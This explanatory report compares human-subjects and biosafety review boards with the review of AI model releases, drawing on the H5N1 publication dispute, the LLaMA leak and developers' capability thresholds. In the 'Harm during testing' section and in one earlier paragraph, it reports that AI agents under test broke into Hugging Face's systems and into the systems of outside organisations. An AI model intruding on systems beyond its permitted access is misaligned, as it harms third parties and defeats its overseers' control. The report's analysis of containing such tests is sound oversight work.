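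A project that meets both definitions may still be exempt. The eight exempt categories include ordinary classroom research, surveys that could not identify or harm respondents, brief and harmless experiments with consenting adults, and taste tests of wholesome food. The category that matters most for AI is secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. It needs no consent if the information is publicly available, or if the investigator records it without identities and does not contact the people or try to re-identify them. An IRB still does a limited review of privacy or consent in some exempt categories.

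Research that is not exempt gets either expedited review or review by the full board. A study qualifies for expedited review if it is of a kind listed by HHS and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in a routine medical examination. The chair of the IRB or an experienced member can approve such a study without a meeting but cannot reject it. Minor changes to studies that the IRB has already approved can also get expedited review.

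The Common Rule also limits what a board may weigh when it reviews a study. The risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. It therefore weighs the value of the knowledge but not the harm that someone might later do with it. The clause presumably keeps boards from blocking research because they dislike where its conclusions might lead.

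Boards are somewhat less narrow in practice. HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a paper from a federal advisory committee, says that the regulations barely address people who are not subjects, but that IRBs commonly consider risks to them and their communities. Investigators must also report unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". This practice seems to concern harm from carrying out a study, such as an infection that a participant takes home, and does not clearly cover harm from what other people later do with the results.

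### Why a model trained on web text falls outside

If a university laboratory with a federal grant trains a language model on billions of web pages, the Common Rule clearly binds the university. The work is probably research, at least if the laboratory plans to publish what it learns. A company building a product could argue that its work is not research.

The project must also involve human subjects. The laboratory does not interact with the people who wrote the pages, and most of what they posted publicly is not private information. Bernstein and colleagues, who founded Stanford's ESR, point out that the definition also requires the research to be *about* the person. If a study's topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour, IRBs such as Stanford's do not treat it as human subjects research.

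A large scrape of the web will also pick up some material that is private under the definition, such as leaked medical records. The exemption for secondary research seems to cover even this, because it applies to identifiable private information that is publicly available. It is debatable whether the exemption should extend that far. Bernstein and colleagues note that people may not agree that researchers are free to use their public posts, and that anonymised data has been re-identified.

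If a board did take up the project, the long-range clause would exclude the harms that worried people about GPT-2, since fake news and impersonation come from applying the finished model. An IRB could properly review the testing, including the consent form, but would have no say over the model itself. For example, a researcher who asks volunteers to guess whether a person or a model wrote an article is interacting with human subjects, though a short and harmless quiz would probably be exempt.

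Some institutions have worked around these definitions. Microsoft Research has run an ethics review since 2013 that considers communities and societies as well as individuals. Stanford's ESR needs no definition of risky research, because everyone who applies to the participating grant programme must submit a statement about harm to society. The panel then decides which projects need more discussion. In its first year it reviewed 41 proposals, and all of the large ones and 29 per cent of the small ones went through at least one further round. Reviewing everything is a sensible way to avoid classification when there are 41 proposals. It could also have worked for the largest language models of 2022, which were few, but not for every adapted version of them.

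### Risk groups and biosafety levels

The NIH Guidelines define their scope by technique. They now cover RNA and synthetic DNA as well as recombinant DNA. NIH sorts the covered experiments first by organism and then by procedure.

Every microbe belongs to one of four risk groups, according to what it does to healthy adults:

- Group 1 is not associated with disease.
- Group 2 causes disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat.
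- Group 3 causes serious or lethal disease for which treatment or prevention may exist.
- Group 4 is likely to cause serious or lethal disease, and treatment or prevention is not usually available.

The difference between groups 3 and 4 depends largely on whether medicine can prevent or treat the disease, so a virus could move down a group if somebody developed a good vaccine. An equivalent grade for an AI model would have to account for defences, since a model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous where people repair flaws quickly.

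The four biosafety levels are combinations of laboratory practice, equipment and building design. Work that puts recombinant DNA into a group 2 microbe usually takes place at level 2, group 3 work usually at level 3, and group 4 work must take place at level 4. The procedure and the quantity can also change the level. Laboratories may culture dengue viruses, which are in group 2, at level 2, but NIH recommends higher containment for experiments that infect animals with them. Industrial volumes of HIV require a level 3 facility.

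The required containment level can also fall if the laboratory has evidence to support the change. A scientist who moves DNA from a group 4 virus into a harmless bacterium may work at level 2 after showing that the bacterium contains only a fraction of the virus's genome and that this fraction is totally and irreversibly defective. Without that evidence, the experiment stays at level 4. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". The investigator makes the first assessment, and for riskier categories of experiment the IBC must approve both the assessment and the containment level.

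Which experiments need approval, and from whom, depends on six categories:

| Kind of experiment | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, where it is not known to acquire the resistance naturally and this could make disease harder to control | The NIH director and the IBC approve it first, after at least 15 days of public comment |
| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC approve it first |
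| Transferring recombinant or synthetic genetic material into people | The IBC and any other relevant regulators approve it first |
| Most other work with microbes in risk groups 2 to 4, or with their DNA | The IBC approves it first |
| Certain lower-risk work, including some with modified plants | The investigator notifies the IBC when the work begins |
| Exempt work, such as joining DNA from species that exchange genes in nature | Nothing under the Guidelines |

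The two strictest categories cover the drug-resistance and toxin experiments that Berg's panel had asked scientists to put off in 1974. For ordinary IBC approvals, the investigator files a short document that lists the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the host and the vector (the plasmid or virus that carries the DNA into it), any foreign protein that the host will make, and the planned containment. A committee can classify most experiments from those five facts, but nobody has found a similarly short list of facts for classifying language models.

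The Guidelines also cover harmless parts that become harmful when combined. When an organism combines sequences from several sources, NIH suggests starting from the highest risk group among those sources and assuming that each sequence will work as it did in its original host. If the combination might do more than its parts do separately, the committee can require stricter containment until someone tests it.

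### Biology is moving away from its own lists

NIH made the technique its trigger for review in 1976 because the technique was what worried people. It now wants to replace that trigger. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes a policy for all biohazards that would also remove "red tape" for low-risk work. The policy would cover natural microbes that cause human disease, which the current Guidelines cover only when they are used with recombinant or synthetic material (NIH, 2026). It would no longer cover modified plants. One IBC member could approve some low-risk classes of experiment without the full committee, which the current rules forbid. NIH is taking comments until 19 October 2026, so the details may change.

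A separate US policy, dated 20 July 2026, goes further. It covers gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger harmful abilities. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it replaces a system based mainly on lists with one based on outcomes. Work on any biological agent is barred from federal funding if it seeks, achieves or substantially risks certain results, such as resistance to treatment or easier spread, and significant negative consequences for society could follow. Institutions must check all their life-science research against these criteria, including work that nobody suspects is dangerous.

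The policy's concern with consequences for society is nearly the opposite of the Common Rule's long-range clause, and closer to what release review for AI would need. But the policy would still miss most AI models. Wain-Hobson (2026) explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, published in a newsletter for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, that the policy covers computer-based research that results in a dangerous biological agent but mostly exempts work that stays purely computational. A model that could help somebody design such an agent would not by itself trigger review. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

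An outcome test adapts better than a list, but someone has to predict the outcome. Biologists can at least reason from decades of experience with related microbes, while a new language model's abilities are discovered mostly through testing after training.

### What the list would be for a general-purpose model

The most obvious equivalent of a technique trigger is model size. Developers know roughly how large a model will be before they train it, and outsiders can check the figure more easily than a judgement about harm. The European Union's AI Act later used a similar trigger, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But size is a crude guide to danger. A small model trained on relevant biological data might be more useful to someone planning a poisoning than a much larger one trained on novels.

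The Partnership on AI tried to name the features that matter. Its 2021 white paper lists six factors that might put research at a higher risk level, and besides scalability, impersonation and threats to rights they include:

- research that implicates vulnerable communities or involves protected characteristics such as race;
- a significant advance in a contentious domain;
- a radical departure from common machine learning designs, or a paradigm shift.

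The last of these factors is a poor guide to language models. GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2 with the same basic design, and its novelty lay in what the extra size let it do. The impersonation factor, by contrast, would have applied to nearly every model that writes fluent text. The factors also have no cut-off points, and the Partnership on AI attached no precautions to a higher level beyond additional scrutiny, whereas a biosafety level specifies a lab's doors and airflow.

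The white paper gives part of the reason in a comment on how much discussion of harm a paper needs. A new method of training neural networks is so far from any application that its possible consequences are too many to list, whereas a system that predicts people's social or economic behaviour has a few fairly clear ones. A foundation model has as many possible uses as the training method, and some are as immediately harmful as the worst uses of the prediction system.

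Ovadya and Whittlestone described three difficulties in 2019 that apply to any list of this kind. The first, which they called the composition problem, is that harmless pieces can combine into something harmful. They thought it might be particularly hard in machine learning because people can easily adapt a model trained for one task to another. An IBC can deal with combinations because the laboratory that joins the sequences has to register the experiment. But when a model is released, one group has trained it, another adapts it and a third connects it to other software, so no single form describes the result.

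Progress is also gradual, so it is difficult to say where dangerous research begins. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the slow drip problem. Each new version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released was two to three times the size of the one before, and there was no clear step at which the model became dangerous. A laboratory knows whether it is handling Ebola, even though the boundaries between microbes are blurred too. A regulator could set an arbitrary threshold, as the law does with speed limits. That works as long as the measure tracks the danger, but in 2019 nobody had such a measure for language models.

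The hardest problem seems to be conflation, which arises in fields where the legitimate goal is also the dangerous capability. A system that holds a convincing conversation can support a lonely person or manipulate millions, and the abilities needed for each are nearly the same. The nearest parallel in biology is gain-of-function research, where a scientist may make a virus spread more easily to learn how it could start a pandemic. Biologists can restrict that research as an unusual category without stopping most of virology, but a ban on convincing dialogue would end much of the work on language models.

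Ovadya and Whittlestone also offered the beginnings of a better test, based on who could use the research and how much skill they would need. Finished software that anyone can run raises the risk from people with little technical skill. Model files, training data or code raise the risk from people with some expertise. Drawing attention to an idea can help people who had not thought of it. On this view, a board would have to grade the model and the form of release together, because the same model presents different risks behind a filtered interface and as a download.

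### Capability thresholds

Developers eventually adopted capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and the precautions the developer will take once tests suggest that a model has it. Because a threshold does not depend on how the model works or how large it is, it avoids some of the problems with lists.

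Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known early scheme, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet offer much practical help beyond what a search engine provides. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that could act on their own to a limited extent. Each level carried requirements for protecting the weights from theft and preventing misuse by customers. Anthropic did not define level 4 at first but planned to do so before any model reached level 3.

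The comparison with search engines and textbooks means that the trigger is the *additional* danger from the model. The NIH risk groups involve no such comparison. A developer has to estimate what a malicious person could have done without the model, and there may be little good evidence on that. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. NIH similarly advises starting with strict precautions for untested combinations of genes and relaxing them if the evidence allows.

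OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, grades several kinds of ability separately. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework calls for safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones.

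Models have since reached both grades. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that programming model as High in cybersecurity, which it described as a precaution. It was the first launch to which the company had applied the grade. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The grade affected the form of the release without stopping it, much as a biosafety level determines which laboratory may do an experiment.

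These schemes cover only the dangers written into them. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to other company policies. Mass-produced propaganda was one of the main worries about GPT-2, so a trigger of this kind would no longer catch the harm that started the discussion.

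### Who writes the grades

In biology, the investigator makes the first assessment, but NIH sets the scale by keeping the list of risk groups. Under the current rules, an IBC also needs NIH's approval before it can lower a project's containment level. Changing the scale is slow. NIH announced a review in September 2025, held six regional listening sessions and took comments from researchers and the public before publishing its 2026 draft. It then allowed two months for comments on the text.

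AI developers write their own risk scales, grade their own models against them and can change the scales when they like. Anthropic needed no outside approval for the comprehensive rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

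There is a good argument for letting rules like these change. The Asilomar grades were interim too, and NIH later loosened its Guidelines. A company that could never revise a threshold written in 2023 would be stuck with guesses about models that did not yet exist. Failures, as well as competition, can prompt a revision. Axios reported that OpenAI decided to rewrite its safety rules in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. But NIH relaxed its rules because the feared harm had not appeared, while Anthropic reportedly made its change because rivals might get ahead, which is not evidence that the models had become safer.

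Self-grading has had some effect. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber grade although that meant restricting a product it wanted to sell. Other judgements are harder for outsiders to assess. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That may well be right, since helping a capable group differs from making a new kind of weapon possible, but Anthropic both drew that distinction and applied it to its own model.

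The Partnership on AI had warned conferences about a similar incentive in 2021. If reviewers judge a paper only by the risks its authors disclose, the authors may be tempted to play those risks down. A developer whose own threshold could delay a launch has the same temptation, both when it writes the threshold and when it tests the model.

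## Approving an experiment and approving a release

A review scheme must specify when review happens as well as which work needs it. IRBs and IBCs review a plan before any volunteer enrolls or any gene is inserted into a bacterium, and they keep some control while the work continues. A board for AI releases would review a model that already exists. If the developer then published the weights, the board could not undo the release.

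### Control after approval

An IRB can approve a study, reject it or require changes. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year and can send someone to observe them. It can suspend or end a study that violates the board's conditions or unexpectedly causes participants serious harm. An IBC also checks work periodically, and investigators must report significant accidents and violations. An institution can stop a project that breaks the rules.

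These powers are useful because the work is still under way and somebody knows where it is. When an IRB halts a drug trial, no more volunteers take the drug. When a laboratory abandons an experiment, it can destroy the bacteria. An organism that has escaped may be impossible to recall, which is why biologists put so much effort into containment. A developer that releases open weights deliberately distributes copies that it may also be unable to recall.

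A developer has little control over a model once other people have copies, as Meta found in 2023. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, non-profits and companies had to apply for the weights, Meta decided case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Several proposals from the previous four years had called for a similar arrangement. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta got some websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them directly.

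By the middle of March a programmer had run the smallest model on a laptop, and a Stanford group had trained it to follow instructions for less than $600. The group put a public demonstration of its version, Alpaca, online and took it down within days, partly because the model made things up. The group could withdraw the demonstration because it ran on computers they controlled, whereas Meta had no way to recall the leaked weights.

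No catastrophe followed, and in July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak is therefore evidence about whether a developer can control files it has shared, not about whether sharing them does harm. A board reviewing Meta's plan in January 2023 might well have approved it, since the plan was more cautious than publishing the files. Two months later, the leak would have left the approved restrictions with very little effect. To have any real effect, conditions such as fewer recipients or traceable copies had to be in place before Meta shared the first file.

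### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biology came closest to release review in a dispute over two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced at a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had similar results. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

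The experiments had already been reviewed. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had worked on his country's code of conduct for biosecurity, recounted the history in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier had obtained NIH funding four or five years before the Malta conference, his laboratory had raised its containment for the work, and he had complied with Dutch and American rules. He had also sat on the advisory board for the code of conduct. Nobody accused him of breaking a rule. Van der Bruggen thought the affair exposed a difference that people had not appreciated before between the security of a laboratory and the security of the information that comes out of it.

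US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to read the two manuscripts. Late in 2011 it recommended unanimously that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and forwarded the advice, which was not binding. In an article collected with other official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members described the recommendation as unprecedented in the life sciences and the situation as another "Asilomar-type moment".

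On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research of this kind. It lasted a year, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The journals held the papers back in the meantime.

The board's plan depended on giving the missing details to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous strains, and the US government started working out how to do so. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They could not see how to make the plan work, because someone would have had to decide who qualified for access, run the system and keep the details secret among recipients around the world. Knowledgeable scientists could also have worked out what was missing,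 because the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

### Why the board reversed itself

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, along with unpublished data and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the majority's reasons:

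- The revised papers did not seem to give anyone what they needed for misuse in the near future. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.
- New information about the virus in the wild suggested that knowing the mutations could help surveillance and vaccine planning.
- Countries share flu samples and data in the expectation that others will share too, and cutting the papers might have damaged that cooperation.

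The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was still immediately useful to someone who wanted to do harm. They read the same data as showing that the altered virus spread between ferrets and seemed to be as dangerous as the original. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time to stop it. The two sides disagreed about how lethal the virus was and whether health officials could use the information.

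The board dropped its advice partly because new evidence made the risk look smaller and partly because redaction, the middle option, had proved unworkable. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency wanted the job. The board did not list this among its reasons for supporting publication, but it did call such a mechanism a critical need. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether a board's advice to withhold something would hold up.

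### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law that allowed it, so the government turned to export controls on goods and knowledge that could help someone make weapons. These controls, though written for another purpose, were the only binding power in the affair. The ministry held that sending the details outside the European Union, to *Science* in the United States, required a licence. Fouchier at first intended to submit the paper without one. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines.

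Fouchier applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the export licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement, which a district court upheld in September 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 because Erasmus had been given its licence and so had nothing to complain of. That left the main legal question open. The European rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier had claimed the exemption, although at other times he described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, a presentation to a meeting on biological weapons, complained that the legal basis for licensing publications was still unclear.

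Export control was also an awkward way to control publication. Formally, a paper in a Dutch journal might not have needed a licence, though it would have reached the rest of the world within days. A conference talk or an e-mail to a colleague abroad might have needed one, and Fouchier had already presented his first results in Malta. Still, the licence made publication wait for a decision by someone with legal authority, which the NSABB could not make it do. It probably worked because Fouchier was a named researcher at a known institution who wanted credit for his paper, whereas the person who leaked LLaMA was anonymous.

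### What the Partnership on AI took from it

The Partnership on AI studied this case to see what it could teach AI researchers, first in *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020) and then in its white paper the following year. Because the board reversed its advice, the white paper questions whether anyone would have followed the original recommendation. The journals did hold the papers for months on advice that nobody could enforce, but this doesn't show whether they would have accepted permanent cuts.

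The Partnership on AI placed more weight on timing. It wanted research leaders to ask about harmful consequences when an idea first comes up, because the team can still change its plans. It argued that if they did, conferences and journals would rarely need to withhold a paper. For papers that still looked dangerous, it recommended a separate review by experts from several disciplines, who would look for an acceptable way to publish, such as cutting sensitive parts, releasing in stages or giving code only to vetted people. It also worried that a single evaluation might create false confidence, and wanted the assessment to continue as the research developed.

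The NSABB had reached much the same view of its own role, writing that institutions should catch dual-use problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready. A US policy issued the same week directed funding agencies to look for such problems in proposals involving 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Epstein judges that the policy would have caught the H5N1 work if it had been in place at the time.

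Another framework, in 2013, set seven conditions for funding the riskiest H5N1 experiments, including that the researchers expected to share their results widely. Under that rule, an experiment whose results would be too dangerous to publish should not be funded. An AI developer could similarly ask, before training a model, whether it would be willing to release what it expects to get. The answer would be less reliable than in virology, because a developer knows less about what a new model will be able to do.

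Redaction works better for language models than it did for the virus papers. A virologist could have filled the gaps in Fouchier's paper from general knowledge, but someone who reads a paper about GPT-3 without getting the weights still needs the money to train a similar model. This protection weakens as training gets cheaper, and it was already weak for GPT-2, which outsiders replicated within months. Giving the sensitive part only to approved people is also technically easier for AI, since they can use a model through an interface without holding a copy. Meta gave approved people copies of its model, and ran into the confidentiality problem the WHO group had expected.

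### When publication helps defenders

The NSABB was trying to judge whether a publication would help people who want to cause harm more than people who want to prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this for AI research. It deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a paper could fail its test and still be worth publishing.

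On the attacker's side, they first ask whether the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from other attackers. If so, publication changes little. They then ask whether the attacker could use it, which depends on whether attackers read research, how much money and skill they would need to add, and whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack, as when a detector's design shows how to avoid it.

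Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what the developer publishes. A new idea helps strong teams that had nearly found it themselves, and code helps weaker teams. Weights are especially valuable to people who could not afford to train the model, including most of those who downloaded LLaMA.

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a defence once they know of the danger, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The NSABB dissenters made this kind of argument when they doubted that the people doing surveillance could act on the mutation data.

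Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a lot to ask of a single laboratory, which is worse off for holding back and may achieve nothing if its rivals publish. A board with authority over the whole field would naturally ask this question, which seems to be one of the better arguments for having a board.

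### Why the answer from computer security does not carry over

Much of the debate about GPT-2 borrowed its terms from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maker privately and publish later. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and its critics drew on the same field. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced GROVER, a model built to write fake news so that others could study it, argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to know what they faced. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

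Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing a software flaw often improves security. The maker can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also likely to find the flaw on their own.

Other fields lack some of these conditions. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

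AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to fix than code. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, criminals committed fraud by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People rely on voices to know who is speaking, and no software update can change that. Warning the public about fake text may also make people distrust true text.

Defenders can try to detect machine-made text, and GROVER was good at recognising its own output. But when its makers removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to spot unless they retrained the detector on many such articles. Detecting fake voices might mean monitoring telephone calls. The companies best placed to defend, such as Facebook, employ many AI researchers and might well have made the discovery themselves.

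Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't estimate the fraction or give a way to measure the factors, so two reasonable boards could apply their framework to the same model and disagree. Their argument is weakest where AI threatens software itself, because defenders can use a model that finds flaws in programs to find and repair the same flaws, provided they get it first and work quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, which resembles the head start a software maker gets before a flaw becomes public.

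### What survives of continuing review

How much control remains after a release depends on its form:

| Power after approval | Access through an API | Staged release of weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how people use the model | Yes, from the developer's records | Partly, from what outsiders report between stages | Only from what users make public |
| Change the conditions | Yes, for every user at once | Only for versions not yet out | No, except for future models |
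| Exclude one user | Yes | Not from versions already out | No |
| Stop | Yes, though earlier outputs remain | The developer can cancel later stages | No |

Releasing a model through an API preserves nearly everything that makes continuing review work. In 2021, OpenAI found that players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, were producing sexual stories about children, and it told the game's maker to act. An IRB that learned of a new risk to participants would respond in much the same way, but OpenAI was supervising its own customers and had no review board overseeing it.

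Offering a model only through an API does not fully contain its abilities. The Stanford group trained Alpaca on about 52,000 examples that it had generated with one of OpenAI's models, through the API, for a few hundred dollars. Alpaca was much weaker than the model it imitated, but OpenAI could not recall the examples. Someone might also steal the weights from the developer. Still, an API gives the developer far more control than publishing the model's files does.

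Staged release lets a developer keep some control between stages. OpenAI watched for misuse between the versions of GPT-2 and reported no strong evidence of it when it published the full model. If it had found such evidence, it could have withheld the larger versions but not recalled the smaller ones already released. The GROVER team staged its release by audience, sending the largest weights to researchers who asked and releasing them publicly some months later. That works only if the early recipients keep the files to themselves, which becomes less likely as their number grows.

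A developer that releases open weights can still sue identifiable people who breach its licence, and it can learn from misuse before releasing its next model. Otherwise the release decision is final, so a board reviewing open weights would need stronger evidence beforehand than an IRB needs to approve a study it can later stop. Openness partly offsets this because outsiders can examine the model thoroughly and find problems the developer missed, though only after the weights are public.

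This gives a board a reason to ask for an API release before open weights, because an API release can be reversed and provides evidence for the decision on open weights. That evidence is incomplete, since a model's good behaviour behind an API does not show how people will use it once they can retrain it.

### Harm during testing

The proposals of 2019 to 2022 mostly assumed that the danger begins when a model is released. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, according to OpenAI's technical report, and models that Anthropic was testing broke into the systems of outside organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's report of Anthropic's disclosure. The harm came from the tests, so a board that reviewed only releases would have had no reason to intervene.

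An IBC looks like the better precedent for this kind of harm. It reviews an experiment beforehand, asking how the laboratory will contain the material and what will happen if containment fails. A committee for AI tests could ask what a model under test can reach, who is watching it and who can stop it. It would also have powers that a release board loses once the weights are released, because a test runs on the developer's machines and somebody can switch it off. The committee could inspect those machines as an IBC inspects a laboratory.

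The H5N1 debate moved in the same direction. It began with the fear that terrorists would read the papers and, according to van der Bruggen, shifted towards laboratory accidents. In 2014 leading US government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House paused funding for certain experiments that could make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. None of the accidents had involved such experiments, but if the best-equipped laboratories could make these mistakes, they could presumably make them with an enhanced virus too.

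The same accidents suggest that we should not expect too much of experiment review, since they happened in laboratories with extensive safety rules. It is also hard to predict what an experiment will produce. According to van der Bruggen, Fouchier and his team were surprised that their virus spread through the air, although they had set out to study whether it could. AI developers test models largely because they do not know what the models can do, so a committee would often have to approve a test without knowing how much containment it needs. The committee could copy NIH's practice of starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as evidence comes in, but that would slow the testing that helps developers find dangers before the public does.

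Experiment review also would not deal with fake news, impersonation or fraud, which need a model that people outside the developer can use. Fouchier's work had passed review by his laboratory and his funder, but people still had to argue over whether to publish it. A developer with perfectly contained tests would likewise still have to decide whether to publish the weights. Test review and release review address different harms, and the incidents of 2026 make a stronger case for adding test review than for dropping release review.

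After the Fouchier affair, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a small permanent board that scientists could consult at any point from the grant application to the finished paper, because circumstances and results change along the way. The Dutch government declined in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices already had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and so not independent.

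## Who sits on the board and who has the last word

The university or hospital that wants to do the research usually appoints the IRB or IBC members who review it, a weakness like the one van der Bruggen saw in the Dutch offices. US rules compensate by setting requirements for part of the membership and, for IRBs, by barring the institution from approving a study that the board has not approved.

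### From submission to decision

An investigator who wants to study people sends the IRB a protocol describing what will happen to them, along with the consent form, recruitment advertisements and any questionnaires. Staff usually pick out the exempt and expedited cases. For a full review, one or two members typically study the file closely and present it at a meeting, where the board discusses it and votes. The board checks, among other things, that the investigator will avoid unnecessary risk, select participants fairly, protect their privacy and get their informed consent. The changes it asks for often concern the consent form. If it refuses the study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator reply.

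An IBC bases its review on a short document that the investigator files. Members check the biosafety level, the laboratory, the procedures and the staff's training, and they can require stricter containment.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires an IRB to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. The NIH Guidelines set the same minimum for an IBC, but the other rules differ:

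| | IRB | IBC |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | At least one member concerned mainly with science and one concerned mainly with other things | Collective knowledge of recombinant DNA work and its safety, with specialists for some plant, animal and high-containment experiments |
| Outside members | At least one person with no other tie to the institution | At least two, who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment |
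| Conflicts of interest | A member with a conflicting interest may only answer the board's questions | The same, for a member who works on the project or has a direct financial interest in it |
| Records | Minutes with attendance, vote counts and reasons for refusals, which federal officials may inspect | Minutes that anyone may request and that, for meetings since June 2025, institutions must post online |

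An IRB's outside member has fairly little power. A vote is valid without the outside member as long as a majority of members are present and at least one of them is a nonscientist. One person can also serve as both the outside member and the nonscientist. A lone outsider on a board of fifteen can ask awkward questions but cannot block a decision.

The rule about who has the last word is stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials of the institution may refuse a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The Food and Drug Administration's rules for IRBs contain the same provision, in eCFR's *Review by institution*. A hospital director who disagrees with a refusal can argue with the board, and could eventually appoint different members, but cannot let the study start. The NIH Guidelines have much the same effect, since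 they require IBC approval before most riskier experiments begin.

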